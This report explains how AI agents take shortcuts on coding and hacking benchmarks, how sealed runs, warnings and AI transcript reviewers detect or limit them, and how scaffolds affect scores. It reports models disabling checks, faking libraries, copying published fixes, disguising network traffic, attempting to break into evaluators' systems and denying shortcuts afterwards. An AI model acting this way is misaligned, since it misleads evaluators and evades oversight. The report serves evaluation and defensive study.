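A model can also pass by interfering with the grader, or by satisfying it without doing the task. CAISI asked o4-mini to fix a bug that made an internal check fail, and o4-mini disabled the check. Models also tried to edit the tests, but this never worked because the scoring software restores the tests before using them.

In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) found a weakness that restoring the tests doesn't fix. The original SWE-bench Pro graded each solution in the environment where the agent had worked, so anything else the agent had changed there could affect the result. With the network closed, some agents that couldn't download a software library made a fake version of it, and their solutions passed. Dan and colleagues now copy only the agent's changes to the project into a fresh environment and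 run the tests there, where the solutions that relied on fake libraries failed. They also inspect the submitted changes, because a fake library among them would be copied too.

CAISI found that successful shortcuts were rare. Hamin and Edelman report that they accounted for at least 0.3% of CAISI's runs on Cybench, 0.3% on SWE-bench Verified and 4.8% on CVE-Bench. These figures come from models released in 2025 or earlier, so they are not good evidence that shortcuts are rare in newer models. *Every Model Cheats* reported 15% for Cybench, but used a broader definition.

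### CAISI's access rules

In CAISI's tests, models used the internet mostly to install software. In hacking tests they also consulted documentation and reference sheets. CAISI therefore now runs coding tests fully offline, but lets models in hacking tests install software and visit a list of approved sites.

CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. The benchmark's documentation didn't specify a setting, so CAISI learned of the difference only by reading transcripts that the others had posted. Two scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable if the models had different access, and CAISI wants benchmark developers to state what access a model should have.

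A model limited to a list of approved sites can still get leaked answers. If the list includes sites that supply software packages, the model may be able to install a later version of the program it is supposed to repair, as o3 did. Dan and colleagues avoid this by leaving the network open only while the evaluator's software sets up the environment and again for grading. While the agent works, it can connect only to the server that runs the model. They also switch off web tools that run on other computers, since blocking the test machine's connection would not affect those. In one run, Gemini disguised a request for a software package as traffic to the model's server, but the system refused it.

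### Cursor's open and sealed runs

For the sealed runs, Jain replaced each project's history with a single entry before the agent started and restored the original for grading. Jain also blocked network access except to approved package sites, a restriction Jain describes as "best-effort". The runs used SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, which uses bugs from projects in several programming languages.

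| Model | Pro, open | Pro, sealed | Drop on Pro | Drop on Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 points | 9.1 points |
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 points | 7.5 points |
| Opus 4.6 | Not given | Not given | Under 1 point | Under 1 point |

Cursor has a commercial interest in discrediting public benchmarks, but its own model's score dropped the most on SWE-bench Pro, which makes the study more credible.

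Open runs inflated both the apparent progress from one model to the next and the apparent benefit of more effort. On SWE-bench Multilingual, with both models at maximum effort, Opus 4.8 beat Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points in the open runs but by only 6.0 in the sealed runs. Raising Opus 4.8 from its lowest effort setting to its highest added 11.7 points in the open runs and 7.7 in the sealed ones.

Jain concludes that newer, more advanced models take these shortcuts far more often, but notes that GPT models didn't show the same increase. But in a test by Dan and colleagues with the network open, the newer Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs (5%), whereas Jain's reviewer found that Opus 4.8 had copied a fix from the web in 57% of its attempts. The two studies used different scaffolds and counted different things, but the contrast is too large to support a simple upward trend. In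 its hacking tests, AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it attempted to cheat.

The drop in score from sealing also depends on the scaffold and the prompt. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) kept the internet off throughout and removed only the future history from SWE-bench Pro. Opus 4.6 fell 6.9 points, from 57.5% to 50.6%, a much larger drop than Jain found for the same model after blocking both the history and most of the web. Gupta and colleagues ran every task five times, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Their scaffold encouraged models to use their tools heavily, which may have made Opus 4.6 search the history more often. The scores of most other models they tested barely changed.

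They also told four Qwen models to inspect a project's history before editing any file. With this instruction, Qwen3.6 27B scored 17.1 points higher with the future history in place than without it, compared with 1.7 points higher under the normal prompt. Jain similarly saw more attempts to find the fix after telling a model to work without stopping. Because the drop can depend on the prompt, an evaluator can't correct an open score by subtracting somebody else's published drop, even for the same model and benchmark.

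### How many retrieved answers the model needed

Sealing removed far fewer of Opus 4.8's successes than the 63% that Jain's reviewer attributed to retrieval. The scores make it possible to estimate how many of those tasks the model could have solved anyway:

- Successes with a retrieved fix: 0.63 × 87.1 = 54.9 points.
- Successes without one: 87.1 − 54.9 = 32.2 points.
- Sealed score: 73.0 points, which is 40.8 more than 32.2.

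If the model in the sealed run solved every task it had solved without retrieval in the open run, and none of the tasks it had failed there, the extra 40.8 points came from tasks where it had retrieved the fix. That would mean it solved about 74% of those tasks (40.8 / 54.9) without help.

This is only an estimate, because models don't solve exactly the same tasks every time, but we can also calculate a minimum. Opus 4.8 had solved 32.2% of the benchmark's tasks without retrieving a fix and failed 12.9%, which together make up 45.1%. Even if it solved all of these in the sealed run, the other 27.9 points of its score had to come from tasks where it had retrieved the fix, or about half of those tasks. If the reviewer's labels were accurate, Opus 4.8 could solve at least half of the retrieved tasks on its own, and probably about three-quarters.

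Dan and colleagues checked this more directly with an unnamed leading model. It had copied the published fix on 351 tasks that it solved. When they blocked GitHub, it still solved 237 of them (68%). The 114 it no longer solved amount to 15.6 percentage points on a benchmark of 731 tasks, close to the 14.1 that Opus 4.8 lost in Jain's study.

Counting every retrieved success as a failure would give Opus 4.8 a score of 32.2%, which is far too low. The sealed score is a much better estimate of what the model can do without looking up the fix.

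### When sealing removes legitimate help

A sealed run can also underestimate a model, because programmers use the internet for more than finding finished solutions. Some bug reports link to pages or images that explain the problem. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) acknowledges that blocking the web may hide this material, but accepts the loss because the risk of leaks is greater. Its rules also forbid looking at a project's history, and where the scaffold can't enforce this, the evaluators fail any run that used certain history commands. This penalizes a model that looked at the history for ordinary reasons and would have solved the task anyway.

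Other evaluations restrict internet access only partly. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026), which had AI agents work on a standard type of logic problem, reports that it was nearly impossible to stop agents with internet access from accidentally leaking information about the withheld test problems. But the researchers wanted the agents to be able to install software, so they disabled the search tool and told the agents not to use the internet. They concede that full network isolation would be more robust.

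An evaluator could estimate how much legitimate help a sealed run removes by repeating the comparison on similar tasks that have no published solution. Suppose sealing lowers a model's score by 14 points on the public tasks and by 3 on the new ones. The model can't have looked up solutions to the new tasks, so the 3 points reflect the loss of documentation and other ordinary help. About 11 of the 14 points would be due to looking up solutions. Both samples need to be large, since a 3-point difference can easily be noise.

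Tests of dangerous capabilities may need a run with internet access, because a sealed test could make a model look safer than it is. AISI gives models internet access in some hacking tests because a capable human attacker would have it. The evaluator still has to keep solutions to the specific tasks out of reach, and open access can also put other people's systems at risk. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. In an earlier incident, AISI had accidentally made a task impossible to solve, and the model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems. AISI says the attempt did no damage but could have succeeded against less secure systems.

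### Warning the model

Warnings take almost no effort to add and leave legitimate access intact. *Every Model Cheats* reports a July 2026 test of warnings on 22 models by the security company dreadnode. Each model had web access and attempted the same 23 Cybench challenges under three prompts. The first prompt had no rule against cheating. The second had a mild warning that told the model to solve the challenge legitimately and not to search for the answer online or in the test files. The third had a sterner warning that said the evaluators were monitoring the test, listed the prohibited actions and threatened automatic failure for any violation.

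The clean solve rate is the share of tasks passed with no sign of a forbidden shortcut.

| Prompt | Attempts | Tried a shortcut | Passed | Clean solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 506 | 33.0% | 210 (41.5%) | 132 (26.1%) |
| Milder warning | 483 | 18.6% | 204 (42.2%) | 174 (36.0%) |
| Sterner warning | 506 | 8.5% | 185 (36.6%) | 174 (34.4%) |

The middle row has fewer attempts because the researchers excluded one model, Grok 4.20, which ended most of its runs under that prompt almost immediately. Excluding it from all three rows makes little difference. The clean solve rate is then 26.9% without a warning, 36.0% with the milder warning and 35.8% with the sterner one.

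A warning can't teach a model to hack, so the clean solve rate without one must have understated what the models could do. That rate counts a pass as a failure if the model tried a shortcut, even when the model could have solved the task honestly. The clearest example is Opus 4.8, which passed 19 of the 23 challenges without a warning, but only 8 cleanly. With the milder warning, it passed 20, all cleanly.

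The clean solve rate and the pass rate give a rough range for honest ability. The clean solve rate is the right figure if the models could have solved none of the tasks they passed with a shortcut without one, and the pass rate is right if they could have solved all of them. The range runs from 26.1% to 41.5% without a warning, and from 34.4% to 36.6% with the sterner warning, because the models then passed few tasks with shortcuts. The range does not count attempts where the model tried a shortcut and failed, though some of those might have succeeded if the model had spent its time on the problem.

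The study concludes that warnings have no measurable downside. That may not be true of the sterner warning, under which Opus 4.8 solved 14 challenges, compared with 20 under the milder one. The study estimates that two runs of the same model can differ by about four challenges by chance. A difference of six therefore suggests a real effect, although one such result among 22 models could still arise by chance. A threat of automatic failure might make a model avoid legitimate actions that resemble prohibited ones.

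Warnings didn't work on every model. Under the sterner prompt, eight models still passed at least one challenge with a shortcut, and Grok 4.20 attempted shortcuts on 10 of the 23 challenges, compared with 12 without a warning. In seven cases, a model referred to the rule in its reasoning and then broke it. Models also changed their methods. Attempts that involved searching the web for solutions fell from 161 to 25, while those that involved searching the test environment rose from 15 to 20. Seven models searched the environment only after receiving the sterner warning. That warning named several places where an answer might be, which may have given some models the idea.

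The experiment also can't show why the sterner warning worked better than the milder one, because the sterner warning combined a threat with a more detailed list of rules. *ImpossibleBench* showed, using different prompts, that clear rules can matter even without a threat. Evaluators can use a warning together with a sealed run, but a warning alone doesn't remove the model's access to the answers.

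### Warnings and honesty pledges for people

Warnings also reduce cheating among people, and at least one experiment suggests that they work better than pledges. In *Deterring Cheating in Online Environments*, Corrigan-Gibbs, Gupta and colleagues (2015) studied 404 students in India who took an unsupervised online exam under the same rules against using other materials or getting help. The researchers randomly assigned some students to type out a promise to follow the rules and others to type out a warning about the consequences of cheating, such as suspension of their course account. A third group did neither.

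To detect cheating, the researchers looked for copied answers and set up a decoy website that listed the exam questions and appeared to offer the answers. They caught 34% of the students who had received no message, 25% of those who had made the promise and 15% of those who had read the warning. Only the difference between the warning and no message was statistically significant. In a second exam with 199 students, the cheating rate was 26% without the warning and 13% with it, but with so few students this difference could have been chance. A separate experiment with paid online workers also found that a warning cut cheating by about half.

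The sterner warning cut the AI models' attempts by about three-quarters, but this result isn't directly comparable with the students'. Every student already knew the rules, so the warning could only make them take the rules more seriously. The unwarned models had no rule against searching for the solution, so part of the drop probably came from telling the models the rules.

Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues expected warnings to deter online cheating better than promises. They reasoned that people weigh the benefits of cheating against the risk of punishment, but may not feel very bad about breaking a promise they typed on a website. It isn't clear that either explanation applies to a model. A model may avoid a shortcut because its training taught it to follow instructions, in which case a clear rule could work as well as a threat.

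The wording of a pledge matters for people too. In *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2025) tested 21 honesty oaths on 21,506 people playing an online game in which they could evade taxes for real money. Ten of the oaths significantly improved honesty, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best one nearly halved evasion. In the experiments reported in *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty*, an oath reduced dishonesty by only 0.13 standard deviations on average, and increased it in one experiment.

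Catching people cheating seems to deter them more than warning them that they could be caught. *Information and Credible Sanctions in Curbing Online Cheating Among Undergraduates* describes a randomized study in which telling students that their teachers could detect plagiarism had little effect, but telling them that they had been caught and were now on a watch list reduced later attempts by at least 65%. Evaluators can't directly apply this to a model, because it normally starts each test with no memory of the last one.

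## Reviewing transcripts for shortcuts

Sealing a run and warning the model make shortcuts less likely, but evaluators still have to check what the model did. Psychologists who test people online have only indirect evidence of what participants did.

### Traces of cheating in human tests

Testing software can record how long a person spends on each question, how often they change an answer and when they leave the browser page. The pattern of right and wrong answers can also look suspicious. Most people get easy questions right and start to fail as questions get harder, so someone who fails easy questions but passes very hard ones may have looked up the answers to the hard ones or seen the questions beforehand.

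In *Caught in the Act*, Steger and colleagues tested how well such traces predict cheating. They gave 315 people a knowledge test, first online without supervision and then under supervision in a laboratory. The best predictors were performance on extremely difficult questions, reaction times and switching between browser tabs. Questionnaires measuring honesty and humility, or a tendency to claim knowledge one doesn't have, did not predict cheating.

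Even good traces leave many cheaters undetected. Ranger, Schmidt and Wolgast (2020), in *The Detection of Cheating on E-Exams in Higher Education*, ran a mock exam in a psychology course and had some students cheat, either with advance knowledge of the questions or by colluding. They compared 18 indicators. Some counted how often a student passed a harder question but failed an easier one. Others picked out unusual answer times, frequent changes of answer, or students whose answers matched. A classifier that combined the indicators caught 42% of the cheaters and cleared 99% of the honest students. Its overall accuracy was 95%, but the figures imply that only about 7% of the students cheated, so clearing everyone would have been 93% accurate.

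Each trace also misses some shortcuts. A browser can't detect a phone, and one person in Scherrer and colleagues' experiment used one to photograph the screen. Total test time can be uninformative because looking up answers lengthens it and knowing them beforehand shortens it.

Similar traces can show evaluators which AI transcripts to read first. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers at AISI, CAISI, METR and elsewhere, recommends examining successful runs that took suspiciously few steps and cases where a model solved much harder tasks while failing easier ones.

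### A transcript review, step by step

According to AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, the institute's tests produce thousands of transcripts, each equivalent to dozens of pages. People can't read them all, and spot checks can easily miss rare behaviour. CAISI therefore uses AI models as reviewers. Its practice, which it describes partly in CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), comes down to six steps:

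1. **Write a rubric.** It lists the known shortcuts for the benchmark, with examples of what counts and what doesn't, and has an "other" category for unexpected ones. Reviewers also mark whether a shortcut led directly to the pass.
2. **Give the reviewers the context.** They receive the transcript, the original score and the intended solution, such as the programmers' own fix. Without the score, reviewers struggled to tell whether the model had succeeded. Without the intended solution, they flagged too many legitimate ones.
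3. **Start with over-sensitive reviewers.** They might flag every internet search, or every successful solution that differs from the intended one. People can dismiss a false alarm, but they may never look at a run that no reviewer flagged.
4. **Have people check the flags.** Reviewers give the message numbers that support each flag, so that a person can find the evidence quickly. The evaluators then use the mistakes they find to improve the rubric.
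5. **Combine several reviewers.** Three models each rate their confidence from 1 to 10, and an average of 5 or more counts as a detection. Ratings of 9, 7 and 2 average 6 and count, while ratings of 8, 3 and 2 average 4.3 and don't. Disagreements also help the evaluators find unclear rules.
6. **Store the human labels.** The evaluators can then test each later version of the system on the same transcripts.

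Checking only the flagged runs shows how many flags are wrong, but not how many shortcuts the reviewers missed. Dubois and colleagues therefore advise people to read a sample of unflagged runs too, ideally without knowing what the reviewers decided. They also recommend repeating the checks whenever the evaluator changes the reviewer model.

Clear task rules also make the review easier. When CAISI rewrote its instructions to state what the model could and couldn't do, its reviewers raised fewer false alarms.

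### How often AI reviewers are wrong

*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI models as reviewers on about 5,000 examples of shortcuts and honest work. The two best were right about 93% of the time and wrongly flagged 2% to 4% of the honest examples. On two datasets of long transcripts with tool use, which most resemble the transcripts from agent evaluations, the four strongest models tested on all the data were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate, and the share of shortcuts they caught was 25 to 28 points lower. The datasets differ in more than length, so length may not be the only cause.

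Reviewers can also mistake an honest failure for a shortcut. In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, Kezendirane (2026) had an AI agent match orders to delivery records and scored it by the share of listed orders it marked complete. The agent could raise its score by marking orders it hadn't checked or by removing difficult orders from the list. But an agent that entered a wrong quantity by mistake also got undeserved credit.

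| Reviewer | Shortcut attempts caught | Honest failures wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, narrow definition of manipulation | 13 of 14 | 20 of 35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, broad definition | 4 of 14 | 0 of 35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, broad definition | 9 of 14 | 1 of 35 |
| A program that checks for the two known shortcuts | 14 of 14 | 1 of 35 |

Changing the small Llama model's prompt mostly reduced one kind of error while increasing the other. Gemini, a more capable model, was better at telling shortcuts from mistakes, although 14 attempts are too few for a precise estimate. The simple program did best, so evaluators should use one wherever they can define a shortcut exactly.

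A program can't find a shortcut that nobody has anticipated, and a capable reviewer may not recognize it either. In a further test, scripted agents added and completed orders that weren't part of the task, which raised the share marked complete. Gemini usually described this accurately but flagged none of the 25 cases, even though its prompt defined manipulation as any action that raised the score without real progress. An "other" category in the rubric may therefore catch less than evaluators expect. With the narrower prompt, the Llama model flagged all 25, but its explanations described actions that hadn't happened, so people checking a flag need to check the reason for it too.

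### Comparing many transcripts at once

Some shortcuts are hard to recognize in a single transcript. If a model submits the right answer after two commands, it may have been lucky, but luck is a poor explanation if every other run of that task took fifty commands. *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, by Stein, Brown and colleagues, introduces Meerkat, a system that makes such comparisons.

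Meerkat first groups transcripts with similar content and places related groups close together. An AI agent then receives the transcripts, the groups and a plain-language description of the forbidden behaviour. It searches the groups, looks more closely at suspicious ones and scores each transcript for how likely it is to be part of a violation. An agent searching without these groups often failed on large collections. On transcripts from *ImpossibleBench*, however, Meerkat was only modestly better than a reviewer that read one transcript at a time.

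On Cybench, Meerkat found shortcuts in 16 of 464 successful runs (3.4%), across 13 tasks and four models. Stein and colleagues say this is about four times what earlier audits found. One of those audits, by Hamin and Edelman, reported four cases, but it searched CAISI's own records and all four cases involved solutions from the web, so the comparison doesn't show how many shortcuts CAISI's reviewers missed. Meerkat also found that ForgeCode used stored answers on Terminal-Bench.

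One search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a collection of transcripts is clean. The hardest test had a few related requests for help with hacking hidden among roughly 600 transcripts. Meerkat did better than chance in one of ten runs at its lowest reasoning setting and in five of ten at its highest.

### The UK institute's study of five models

In July 2026, AISI published a study of how often models attempt shortcuts in its hacking tests. An AI reviewer read each model's reasoning and actions. AISI revised the reviewer several times to reduce false alarms, and estimated how often it missed shortcuts by testing it on examples people had identified.

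AISI gives the rates for each model in a chart, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists them. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports 475 runs of each model.

| Model | Runs with an attempted shortcut |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
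| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

With 475 runs, each rate has a margin of error of roughly 3 percentage points. The difference between the top and bottom of the table is probably real, but the order of models with similar rates could be due to chance. The rates include failed attempts, so they can't be compared with Meerkat's 3.4%, which covers only successful runs.

AISI then asked the models whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited. The models didn't consistently admit to the shortcut, and they called it wrong less than half the time. Some acknowledged the action but said the rules allowed it, which AISI accepts may have been a genuine misunderstanding.

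The models' written reasoning was not much more reliable. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of the cases, because it adjusts how much it writes at each step. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the shortcut in 40% of its cases. In other cases, a model wrote about whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. A reviewer has less evidence when the reasoning is missing, so Opus 4.7's lower rate might partly reflect shortcuts the reviewer missed.

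A reviewer has to read the model's commands and their results. In a comparison of 800 examples, the strongest reviewer that Quan and colleagues tested had an AUC of 0.98 with the full transcript and 0.95 without the reasoning. With the reasoning alone, its AUC was 0.65, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance.

For the capability results it publishes, AISI also has people review the transcripts. It says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated in these results without being caught. But AISI would believe this even if both the AI reviewer and the human reviewers had missed a shortcut.

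### Correcting a flag rate for reviewer error

AISI describes its rates as lower bounds because its reviewer may have missed some attempts. False alarms raise the measured rate. If a reviewer wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs, a model that never cheats would appear to cheat in 5% of its runs.

If the evaluator knows how often the reviewer makes each kind of error, it is possible to correct for both. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Let *x* be the true share of passes that used a shortcut, *s* the share of shortcuts the reviewer catches, and *h* the share of honest passes it clears. The share it flags, *f*, consists of the shortcuts it catches and the honest passes it wrongly flags:

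*f* = *s* × *x* + (1 − *h*) × (1 − *x*).

Solving for *x* gives

*x* = (*f* + *h* − 1) / (*s* + *h* − 1).

Suppose the reviewer flags 15% of passes, catches 80% of shortcuts and clears 95% of honest passes. The true share is then (0.15 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.10 / 0.75, or 13.3%. With 300 passes, the numbers work out like this:

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes with a shortcut | 32 | 8 | 40 |
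| Honest passes | 13 | 247 | 260 |
| Total | 45 | 255 | 300 |

The corrected share is close to the flag rate here only because the false flags and missed shortcuts nearly cancel out. More than a quarter of the flags are wrong, and the formula can't identify which ones.

The result also depends heavily on the reviewer's error rates. If the reviewer catches 55% of shortcuts instead of 80%, a drop like the one Quan and colleagues found on long transcripts, the corrected share rises to 20%. If it catches 80% but clears only 90% of honest passes, the share falls to 7.1%. If it clears only 85% of them, the share falls to zero, because false alarms would account for every flag.

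Evaluators have to estimate these error rates from human-labelled transcripts, which adds uncertainty. If the figures of 80% and 95% came from 50 known shortcuts and 100 honest passes, the 95% confidence interval for the share of shortcuts among our 300 passes would run from roughly 6% to 21%. Labelling more honest passes would narrow the interval more than labelling the same number of additional shortcuts.

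The formula works poorly when the reviewer is inaccurate or shortcuts are very rare. As *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out, the estimate is negative if the flag rate is lower than the false-alarm rate. In our example, a flag rate of 3% would give an estimate of −2.7%, which means only that the data are compatible with few or no shortcuts. If the reviewer misses most shortcuts, a flag rate near zero is almost no evidence that shortcuts are rare. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes this problem in reviewers of customer-service-style conversations.

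The correction also assumes that the error rates stay constant, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) acknowledges when it uses the formula. A reviewer tested on one model's web searches may do much worse on another model's attempts to alter the grader. Evaluators should therefore measure the error rates separately for each benchmark and, where they can, for each model.

### Rescoring the flagged runs

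The evaluator also has to decide how to score the flagged runs. CAISI suggests discarding them if violations are rare and automatically counting them as failures if violations are common. The evaluator could also rerun the tasks in a sealed environment. Suppose the 300 passes came from 500 tasks, and the model solves 30 of the 45 flagged tasks on the rerun.

| Treatment of the 45 flagged passes | Calculation | Score |
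|---|---|---|
| Leave them as passes | 300 / 500 | 60% |
| Count them as failures | 255 / 500 | 51% |
| Discard them | 255 / 455 | 56% |
| Rerun them sealed | (255 + 30) / 500 | 57% |

Counting flagged passes as failures gives the clean solve rate, which is a lower bound on the model's ability to solve the tasks without shortcuts. In the example, the reviewer was wrong about 13 of the 45 flagged passes, and the model may have been able to solve some of the other 32 without the shortcut.

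This lower bound depends on how accurate the review is. The remaining 255 passes include eight with shortcuts that the reviewer missed, but the reviewer also wrongly flagged 13 honest passes. The model therefore had 260 honest passes, or 52%, so the bound of 51% holds even if the model could have solved none of those eight tasks honestly. If the reviewer had missed 30 shortcuts and raised no false alarms, the score could have been higher than the model's honest ability. Answers memorized in training can also raise the score without leaving anything for a reviewer to flag.

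Evaluators who discard flagged runs assume that, without shortcuts, the model would have solved those tasks about as often as the others. The resulting score is too high if the model takes shortcuts mainly on tasks it finds hard, and too low if it takes them mainly on easy ones. Discarding runs can also remove the most informative tasks, as METR found when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks.

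METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated those runs:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
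|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The 11.3 hours is best read as a low estimate. It is some evidence that the model can handle tasks of that length, but it doesn't show that the model can't handle longer ones.

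Rerunning the flagged tasks replaces these assumptions with a measurement, but the evaluator has to block the shortcut the model used. GPT-5.6 Sol had extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer to one task, and cutting off internet access would not have prevented that. Rerunning only the flagged tasks can also inflate the score. If a model takes a shortcut only after a legitimate attempt fails, the rerun gives it a second chance that it doesn't get on tasks it failed without taking a shortcut. Rerunning every task under the same restrictions avoids this problem but costs more.

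## Separating the scaffold's contribution from the model's

An evaluator who has isolated the run and reviewed the transcripts can be fairly confident that the system solved the tasks itself. But the system includes the scaffold, and the same model can score quite differently with different software around it.

### What the scaffold does during a run

During a run, the scaffold builds a prompt from the task, its own instructions, a list of tools and the history so far. The model replies with text, which the scaffold interprets as a command and carries out. The scaffold adds the result to the history and prompts the model again, repeating this loop until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit.

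Zhang, Xu and colleagues, who argue that evaluators should disclose their scaffolds, built three to measure the effect of these choices. The table compares the simplest with the most elaborate. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Part of the loop | Minimal scaffold | Full scaffold | Possible effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and tools | Every tool, with long descriptions | Relevant tools only, with short descriptions | Fewer malformed commands and less repeated exploration |
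| Memory | Every earlier step, up to 200,000 tokens | A summary and the five most relevant earlier steps, up to 32,000 tokens | The model is less likely to lose track of what it found |
| Failed commands | A raw error message and no retry | A structured error message and up to three attempts | A brief network fault doesn't cost the model the task |
| Checking | None | A check after every step, and a return to an earlier state if something has gone wrong | The model can correct a failed edit before submitting |
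| Time and steps | 50 steps of up to 120 seconds | The same | Long solutions fail |
| Stopping | Accepts an empty answer | Rejects an empty answer | A model that gives up early may get another chance |

Zhang, Xu and colleagues kept the limits the same in every run, but not all evaluators do. On Scale Labs' official leaderboard for *SWE-Bench Pro*, some models had 50 turns and a spending cap, while others had 250 turns and no cap.

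A scaffold can do so much of the work that the model hardly affects the score. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) describe such a case in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*. In their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, an agent downloads trade records from an unreliable service, removes the duplicates and submits the rest. The original scaffold retried failed downloads, removed duplicates and submitted the records by itself. On the public leaderboard, two leading models scored 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. When the team ran seven models on one task with this scaffold, all seven submitted identical data. With a scaffold that left those decisions to the model, four of the seven submitted perfect records every time and two never got any right.

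### Tracing one model's scores

Claude Opus 4.5's two best-known scores on SWE-bench Pro are 45.9% with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, but the evidence for one is better than the evidence for the other.

The 45.9% comes from Scale Labs, which reports 45.89% with a margin of error of 3.60 points. Zhang, Xu and colleagues took the 55.4% from *SWE-bench Pro*, a page by Morph, which sells a search tool for coding agents. A chart by Quesma (2026) also lists the 55.4%, but as a self-reported score. The chart's only named source is Scale's leaderboard, which has no entry for Claude Code.

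Other evaluators have run the same model on the same 731 public tasks. In *Auggie tops SWE-Bench Pro*, Joobandi (2026) compared three commercial scaffolds, including Auggie, which is made by Joobandi's employer, Augment Code. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) used Terminus-2, a scaffold that gives the model only a command line. CAIS is a non-profit and is separate from the government's CAISI.

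| Scaffold for Opus 4.5 | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Agent | 45.9% | Scale Labs |
| Claude Code | 49.8% | Joobandi |
| Cursor | 50.2% | Joobandi |
| Terminus-2 | 51.4% | CAIS |
| Auggie | 51.8% | Joobandi |
| Claude Code | 55.4% | Self-reported, in Quesma |

Claude Code's two scores differ by 5.6 points, which is more than its 3.9-point lead over SWE-Agent in Joobandi's test, so the often-quoted gap of 9.5 points is probably too large. Joobandi attributes Auggie's lead over the other two products to its code search, but Auggie solved only about 15 more tasks than Claude Code, and the bare command line did almost as well as Auggie.

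Some of the difference between scaffolds may also come from models looking up answers. Morph describes a report that Opus 4.6, working in a scaffold called mini-swe-agent, exploited the projects' stored history in 21% of 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks. The older SWE-agent also left the history in place but omitted it from file listings, so models were less likely to discover it. An evaluator who compares the two scaffolds in open runs could therefore credit mini-swe-agent's design for a higher score that came from leaked answers. Scaffold comparisons are much easier to interpret in sealed runs such as CAIS's, which hid each project's stored history and blocked GitHub.

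Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite a much larger gap from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public project that tests models with several scaffolds. On a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with SWE-Agent and 34% with a general-purpose scaffold.

### The crossed design

To separate the influence of the model from that of the scaffold, an evaluator can run every model with every scaffold on the same tasks. Statisticians call this a crossed or factorial design. Here is an invented example:

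| | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 60 | 55 |
| Model B | 40 | 62 | 51 |
| Average | 45 | 61 | 53 |

Model A beats model B by an average of 4 points across the scaffolds (55 − 51), and scaffold 2 beats scaffold 1 by an average of 16 points across the models (61 − 45). But A leads by 10 points with scaffold 1 and trails by 2 with scaffold 2, so the 4-point average doesn't match the gap between the models on either scaffold. Scaffold 2 adds 22 points to B's score and only 10 to A's. This is called an interaction, meaning that the effect of the scaffold depends on the model.

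Because the model and scaffold interact, no single share of the score belongs to the model. Suppose a company moves from model B with scaffold 1, which scores 40, to model A with scaffold 2, which scores 60. The new model adds 10 points if the company changes it first, but lowers the score by 2 if the company changes the scaffold first. The new scaffold adds 10 points in the first case and 22 in the second, and both accounts are equally correct.

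The averages also depend on which models and scaffolds the evaluator includes. If we replace B with a weak model that scores 10 and 20, the average model effect rises to 40 points and the scaffold effect falls to 10. Whether scaffolds matter more than models can therefore depend on which models are compared.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues ran a crossed design with three models and their three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They averaged each score over two runs.

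| Model | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

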